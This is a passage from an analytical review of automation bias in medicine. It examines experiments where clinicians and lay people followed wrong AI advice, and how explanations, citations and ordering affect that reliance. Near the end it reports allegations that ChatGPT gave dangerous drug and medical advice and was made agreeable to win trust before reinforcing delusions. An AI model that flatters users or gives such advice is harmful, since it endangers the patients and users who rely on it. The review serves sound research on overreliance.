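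It was reasonable for the radiologists to be impressed when the system got its first ten cases right. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was over the last 40 cases, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. But a system that is right 90% of the time would do so about 35% of the time, so a perfect start is compatible with errors in about one in ten later cases.

Experience seems to help, though how much is unclear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had too few readers for this result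 to outweigh the fall among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists.

Outside an experiment, a doctor seldom has such a clear record to judge by. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with a washing machine that keeps underestimating when it will finish. Its owner soon learns to discount the estimate because she can see when the cycle ends. A doctor may never find out whether a model's account of a rare disease was right, and may then rely on the model's reputation instead of experience. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), most psychologists have a limited understanding of AI tools and get what they know mainly from the media and advertising.

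Not all doctors trust AI advice from the start, however. The doctors in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), which evaluated AI advice for people managing type 2 diabetes, saw educational value in the advice, but all of them rejected it as a clinical authority. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who were told which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate and less complete than doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally. These were two separate groups of physicians, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

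People who say that a machine is no authority may still follow its advice when it is wrong. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### The cost of checking

Checking an answer takes time, and people may have sensible reasons to skip it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and many researchers blamed fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought the explanations had not helped because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

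In one study, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who had one followed wrong advice less often. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. The maze task is very different from medicine, because people can see that a wrong path runs into a wall.

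The same account predicts that people will check less as models improve. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches half of all wrong answers. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, a doctor spends a little over two hours checking for each error she catches. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she spends nearly 17 hours. Skipping the check might then be reasonable, provided she remains only 98% confident in the answer and the harm from the 2% of answers that are wrong is tolerable. But her confidence is false if she also counts the reasons she hasn't read in the answer's favour.

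Explanations can help when people have the material they need to check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which supplies everything needed to answer. Participants corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation from a language model. They also agreed with its correct answers more often when they saw an explanation (89.2% against 62.5%). This is good evidence for the checking argument, although people still failed to correct more than half of the errors under the best conditions.

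Clinical questions are seldom so self-contained. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped most in mammography and colonoscopy because the system marks a spot for the doctor to look at. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose may take much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis fits the case of the man with the swollen lips.

### Professional style and citations

Between colleagues, a well-organised argument with references is a sign of care, because it takes a person time to write one. A language model produces one in seconds, whether or not the answer is right. Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning also makes a system seem able to think, and so like something people might defer to. They add that it may not increase deference, because people must also regard the system as more expert than themselves.

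There is some evidence that written explanations themselves increase trust. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge suggested findings on chest X-rays. Each suggestion came with a written explanation, a heat map of the relevant areas, both or neither. Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but one model produced all the suggestions, and the researchers had selected cases so that it was right 70% of the time. Participants liked the written explanations best, and judged the heat-map version to be 17% less accurate than the written one.

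Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the suggested finding was wrong and most of the facts in the written explanation were correct, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Verifying the facts may therefore not be enough to prevent errors. The participants were not specialist radiologists, and they took only about seven seconds longer per X-ray with a written explanation than without one.

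Citations are more informative than style. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

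CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Based on these figures, supporting sources accompanied about 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. Such sources are far better evidence that an answer is right than a fluent rationale, which comes with nearly every answer, and the physicians were right to take notice of them.

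But physicians gave supporting sources too much weight. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw one. Some of this deference was reasonable, because in the 144 cases where a physician judged a source supportive and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121. But once physicians had found a supporting source, they could barely tell CORA's good answers from its bad ones. They gave up their own answer in 77% of those cases when CORA was right and in 65% when it was wrong.

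The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the supportive citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The physicians in this study also had to rate every source, whereas fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against its source, according to Lack and colleagues.

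### The first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure a related quantity, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Averaging the two estimates is usually sensible if the advice is independent and about as reliable as the pathologist's own judgment.

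Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make estimates of this kind for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a good estimate with a bad one after seeing faulty advice. Under time pressure, this happened no more often, but experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them. More experienced experts relied on it less.

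There is little evidence that doctors do much better when they form their own view before consulting AI, as would be expected if the first answer they saw caused most of the harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, compared with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

### What the machine did not mention

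Believing a wrong recommendation is an error of commission. For example, a psychologist might adopt a model's mistaken diagnosis of depression. A professional can also make an error of omission, which van Zyl describes as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. The psychologist might not ask about drinking because it was missing from the model's summary.

Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the fall is large, and it occurred even though the AI had not recommended anything false about those cancers.

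A written rationale could direct a doctor's attention to the considerations it lists, and checking those would not show her what is missing.

Offering practitioners several answers does not clearly stop them from accepting a wrong one. A third group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it 63% of the time if its justification was correct and 80% of the time if the justification was incorrect. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses. This can't fully explain the errors, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the top one was wrong.

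### Whether fluent text makes automation bias worse

Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether language models cause more automation bias than older systems because they argue so well, but calls the idea plausible. Even taken together, the findings above do not establish it. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category, and Rosbach's pathologists saw only a number. Steyvers and colleagues varied the text, but their participants were not experts. Kayser and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing prose with pictures, but they did not compare fluent prose with clumsy prose.

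A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong recommendation and the same stated facts, in polished text for some and rough notes for others. Until someone runs this test, the claim that polished writing makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice remains a reasonable guess. Existing results are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

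A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, suggests that doctors can also believe a model too little. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, and some may have asked the model poor questions. But if they had simply accepted well-argued answers, their scores should have been much closer to the model's.

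## Experiments in which clinicians and lay people were given wrong advice

The checking argument assumes that professionals can tell good reasons from bad and will follow or reject advice accordingly. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. People may follow it because they miss the error, or they may notice the error and follow the advice anyway.

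### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, later published in *NEJM AI*) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient cases) and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

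Physicians given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Three markers, who did not know which group an answer came from, gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, so a physician who repeated a false reason could lose marks. The leading diagnosis alone was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other group.

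These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because the first group received sound recommendations in half of its cases. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If those who did not consult it lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points (28/0.7).

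But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better on their own. It compared perfect advice with advice that was wrong half the time, and few models are wrong that often. If the loss is proportional to the number of errors, advice that is wrong in one case in ten would lower scores by about 3 points compared with perfect advice, and the help in the other nine cases could easily outweigh that. Physicians may also be less watchful when errors are rare, which would make each error more damaging. The trial had no untrained group either, so the course may have helped, but not enough. A later trial of a behavioural nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used six vignettes and trained physicians.

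Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect, and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong lesson. They have a good case on both points. The experiment cited by Sánchez showed that wrong advice can do as much harm when it seems to come from a person, and a physician who distrusts all advice equally loses the benefit of correct advice. However, the comparison with a colleague does not support relying on physicians to check the advice. These physicians had training, reference sources and about 12 minutes per case, and they still missed many of the errors.

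### Lay people and four kinds of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) varied the AI's explanations, which Qazi and colleagues did not do. The 623 participants, who had no medical training, each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI system that helped them was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

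The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each version in percentage points.

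| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased the benefit of right advice by 56% and the harm of wrong advice by 45%. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to follow the AI. If people had used them to tell right predictions from wrong ones, the harm would have shrunk as the benefit grew.

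That can still be worthwhile if the AI is right often enough. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it is right. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation gains an extra 4.8 points when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and loses an extra 6.5 when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). The two balance when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%.

When more than 58% of the advice is correct, the explanation gives better average accuracy than the bare prediction. At the study's rate of 83.3%, the same arithmetic gives a gain of 7.7 points for the explanation (0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1) and 4.7 for the bare prediction, which matches the reported gains apart from rounding.

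A similar calculation shows that the bare prediction is better than no AI, on average, only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time. The version with a written explanation is better than no AI if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. On these figures, any AI accurate enough to help lay people with bare predictions would also help them with explanations added. This counts in favour of explanations, even though people did not use them to catch errors.

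The 58% estimate is very imprecise. The researchers' regression puts the extra harm at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. With the extra benefit held at 4.8, the break-even point could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. The explanation still has a net benefit at 83.3%, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four versions were not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to each prediction the same way if the AI were wrong much more often, which seems unlikely.

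A larger problem is that the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. Suppose right advice mostly spares people a needless appointment, while wrong advice sometimes leads them to ignore a cancer. If misleading one person does as much harm as helping four does good, the break-even point rises to 84% (26/30.8), slightly above the AI's accuracy in the study. A company deciding whether to add explanations to a skin-checking app would need to know how many mistakes of each kind its AI makes.

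Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier to make the predictions, then sent each prediction to GPT-4V and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanations could not have given the real reasons for the predictions. The results therefore apply most directly to post hoc rationalisations, and a model explaining its own diagnosis might do somewhat better. The prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone, as the researchers acknowledge.

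The explanations tended to cite textbook warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. They rarely cited signs that were completely absent. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation cited the fact that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and the participants had learned about it in a tutorial just before the task. They could find it in the photograph, so checking the explanation might well have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

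### Physicians on a harder task

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each saw 12 photographs and typed their three most likely diagnoses, without a list of options. At least eight of the photographs showed one of four conditions that doctors find hard to recognise on darker skin, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

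Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

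The physicians' poor performance on the task weakens this result as evidence for the checking argument. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total, and at 11.5% they would have got about 44 of those cases right on their own. The finding that they resisted wrong advice therefore rests on a few dozen cases in which the AI could have changed a right answer to a wrong one, spread over four kinds of explanation.

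Accuracy also misses some of the ways advice can mislead. A physician who would have diagnosed eczema in a patient with Lyme disease, but switches to the AI's suggestion of ringworm, is wrong either way. Her score stays the same even though the AI has changed her diagnosis and perhaps the treatment. When a clinician's own diagnosis is wrong almost nine times out of ten, it is also a poor standard for checking the AI.

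The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to see whether experience made a difference. They classified a larger share of the students than of the physicians as deferential, meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This fits the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI, but the definition can also include people who ignored it. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing every case that the AI got wrong (0.885^2.5).

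The same flaw affects a finding about lay people. Without AI, the deferential ones had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that those who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but the definition of deference would produce some of the gap by itself, because people who are bad at the task are more likely to misjudge the two photographs that the AI got wrong, with or without its influence.

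Correct predictions raised the physicians' share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points overall. Written explanations seemed to help least, adding 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, though this difference could be due to chance. However, physicians who read the explanations were better at judging when they were right. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. Physicians without AI gave so few correct answers that their confidence had little chance to correlate with accuracy, but the result does suggest that doctors benefit from reading an argument in a way that lay people do not.

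Specialists working in their own field provide better evidence for the checking argument. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were 12.2 points more accurate than doctors without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its brief output. Some of the 7.2-point difference must come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason in steps and 75% when it was not. The 7.2-point difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (P = 0.081).

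GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists in that experiment, so they would have scored higher on average by copying its diagnosis every time. The same was true of the lay people, who scored 75.8% with help from an AI that was right 83.3% of the time. The checking argument is that review makes advice safer, but in both experiments it made the final decisions less accurate than the advice, because people rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. These results don't show that doctors should copy a model, since they may have no idea how accurate it is on their own patients, and average accuracy doesn't measure how serious its errors are.

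### When the AI's answer comes first

If anchoring matters, an AI's answer should mislead people more when they see it before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Half the participants answered from the photograph alone, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. The other half answered first with both the photograph and the prediction, then again with the prediction hidden.

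Showing the prediction first made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers, for lay people or physicians. It seemed to affect deference more. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the prediction came first, though this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so each had about 19 physicians and the increase represents about four people. The flaw in the definition of deference applies to these results too.

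The results are too weak to support Columbia DBMI's suggestion that the timing of a tool's answer can decide whether people catch an error or follow it. Xu and colleagues do report worse outcomes when the AI's answer came first and was wrong. If so, outcomes must have been better when it came first and was right, since overall accuracy was about the same. Seeing the answer early may therefore work like a written explanation, making people follow both good and bad advice more often.

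Earlier research on diagnostic software suggests the same. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its advice before or after giving their own answer. With a good model, asking doctors to answer first probably reduces accuracy only slightly, and it leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the advice. There is not yet good evidence that it prevents many errors.

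### Wrong advice without an argument

People also follow wrong advice that comes with little or no argument, so some of the harm in the trials above would have occurred even if the AI had given no reasons.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. The researchers had made the estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in about half of the reports each resident saw. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

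Residents in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, they chose correctly in 23 of 25 decisions when the AI's estimate was right and 12 of 25 when it gave a falsely low risk. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed training in breast imaging, chose correctly about 90% of the time whether the estimate was right or wrong.

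The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they noticed the errors and acted accordingly, which is what the checking argument depends on. The junior residents' median was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. They apparently had some sense that the wrong estimates were less reliable, but often followed them anyway. Asking a junior doctor whether an AI's advice seems convincing may therefore be a poor way to predict whether she will follow it.

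The experiment was small, and a language model wrote the cases, which may have been unusually tidy. Without answers from the same residents working alone, it is unclear how much of the 32-point gap arose because right estimates helped them and how much because wrong ones misled them. The senior residents did far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because a written report states the findings, whereas radiologists have to find them in a mammogram themselves.

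Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Participants answered first without AI and then with recommendations that could be right or wrong. Overall, having AI made no clear difference to accuracy, but the odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the recommendation was right. People with more experience did better, while those who said they trusted AI more did not do significantly better or worse.

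*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, describes this result as a tenfold increase in the probability of a correct decision. That would be impossible unless people given wrong advice had been right less than 10% of the time. If they were right 40% of the time, for example, the odds of a correct decision would be 0.67. Ten times those odds is 6.7, or a probability of 87%, so accuracy would roughly double. The effect is still large, but a reader who relied on the review would greatly overestimate it.

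Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result immediately after each decision, so they had enough evidence to discover that the labels were wrong.

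The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive to it and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

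However, the physicians were almost exactly right about the patients labelled less sensitive. They had left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated, which gave them a fair comparison. They had left only about three of those labelled highly sensitive untreated, and their rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without allowing for those who would have recovered anyway. The labels still did harm, because nearly half of the patients labelled less sensitive went without a drug that would have helped them.

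In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of those labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. This is a clearer failure, because the physicians had seen many untreated patients recover. Vinas and colleagues point out that following the AI may have been reasonable when the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no other guidance. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether doctors will learn from experience when to distrust an AI system. Real patients recover more slowly and for more complicated reasons, so learning from them would be harder.

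Adding explanations to a biased AI system does not reliably prevent the errors it causes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study, published before most hospitals had tried language models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased system and tested whether explanations based on the patient's images reduced the resulting errors. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. However, the explanations in the study were pictures, and a written argument gives a clinician more to disagree with.

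### What happens in clinics

Experiments like these may exaggerate the danger, because no patient depends on the answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with real patients in two Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing a specialist. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist that included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used it.

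Tao and colleagues were concerned that specialists might simply adopt the chatbot's assessment, so they tested whether a computer could tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from those on patients who had not. It did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in any of five parts, including diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers call these results compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

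It is good evidence against wholesale copying, since pasted text would probably have been easy to detect, but weaker evidence that the chatbot did not influence the specialists. Where the notes were complete enough to compare, PreA's reports agreed with them at least 92% of the time. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as the specialist, a specialist who followed it would write much the same note as one who ignored it. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of the most valuable features, so the suggestions probably affected some decisions. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show what the specialists would have done with a wrong report that they had read for 15 seconds.

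Doctors also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such drafts and found that many primary care doctors missed them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in pilot schemes used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. But the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, so many of the edits may have been cuts. Doctors may read a draft closely enough to shorten it and soften its tone without checking whether the dose in it is right.

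### Right advice with bad reasons

None of these trials was designed to test the effect of bad reasons for a correct recommendation. When researchers make an AI system less accurate, its reasons usually get worse too. For example, in a study of chest images described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images alone and was right 27% of the time. If readers did worse with GPT-4o, the comparison cannot show whether its wrong answers, its bad arguments or both were responsible.

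In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists graded the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps (by 11.7 points) or poorly chosen similar photographs (by 9.2 points). Zewe reports that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. So lay people readily accept a right answer with a bad written reason. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seem to do the same, since they followed right diagnoses about as often whether the step-by-step reasons were right or wrong. But neither team randomly assigned good and bad reasons to the same diagnosis, so cases with bad reasons may differ in other ways.

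*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a more direct design, in which clinicians first chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw the same dose with a false explanation. The researchers made the false explanations by shuffling the patient's features and the weight that the AI had supposedly given each one. Experts then removed any that made sense, and the clinicians were not told that the explanations were false. Any change between the last two steps should therefore come from the explanation or from having another chance to think. The test covered only ten cases, and a list of weights is much less persuasive than a fluent argument.

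A language model could write the rationales for a similar experiment. Researchers would choose correct recommendations and give half of the doctors a supported rationale for each and the other half an unsupported one. The experiment would have to be large if it measured only how often doctors followed the advice. It would need about 1,070 independent judgments in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 94.0% and 90.8%, the figures for Spitzer's radiologists. Each group in the radiology experiment made roughly half that many.

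Even a large experiment could miss the harm from bad reasons if it scored only whether each decision was correct. A doctor who accepted correct advice without noticing that the reason given for it was bad would be scored as correct, and one who noticed and rejected the advice would be scored as incorrect. The harm would be more likely to appear in a later case where the same reason leads to the wrong conclusion, such as a second baby with DiGeorge syndrome whose mother used no substances.

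## Harm recorded in medicine, law and consulting

Researchers running an experiment know which advice was wrong because they planted it, but outside experiments, an incident counts as evidence of harm only if someone can show that a model gave a wrong recommendation or an unsupported rationale, that a person relied on it, and that this caused or worsened a loss. Few recorded incidents meet all three conditions. In medical cases, the loss is usually clear, but the conversation with the model is missing or disputed. In legal cases, the invented source appears in a public filing, but it is often unclear whether the client lost anything because of it.

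### Patients acting alone

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, found advice only on reducing sodium, and decided to try cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Too much bromide can cause psychosis, skin problems and poor coordination, and the level in his blood was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks.

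There is no doubt that the man was harmed, and he said he had relied on ChatGPT. The evidence about what ChatGPT told him is weaker, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account believable but does not establish what he was told.

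The man remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the statement was true but gave no reason to eat bromide, just as the lithium that really was in the newborn's chart gave no reason to diagnose DiGeorge syndrome. The plan was also partly his own. He had studied nutrition at college and saw it as an experiment, so he may have asked a narrow chemical question and supplied the rest of the argument himself. A pharmacist would almost certainly have asked what the substitute was for.

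Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not treat its output as their only source of information. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) describes a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" as a sensationalised version of a less dramatic journal article.

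Several people have gone to court over medical advice from ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from getting treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He had consulted it for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, according to Quartz (2026). He says it told him to rest at home in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

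If Winters's account is accurate, that threshold is a good example of a persuasive unsupported reason, because it is precise, resembles the rules that doctors use, and gives a worried man a reason to wait. But so far it is only his account. Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the case, calls the conversations manipulative and coercive, while OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. A court can order the parties to produce the conversations, so a trial could establish what the chatbot said, which the bromide report could not. Winters would still have to show that seeing a doctor earlier would have prevented the embolism or made it less severe.

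Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a similar claim by the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, about his fatal overdose. They allege that on the day he overdosed, ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, and that it suggested he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

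State governments have made broader allegations. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users to plan violence. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes similar allegations that Florida made in June. OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

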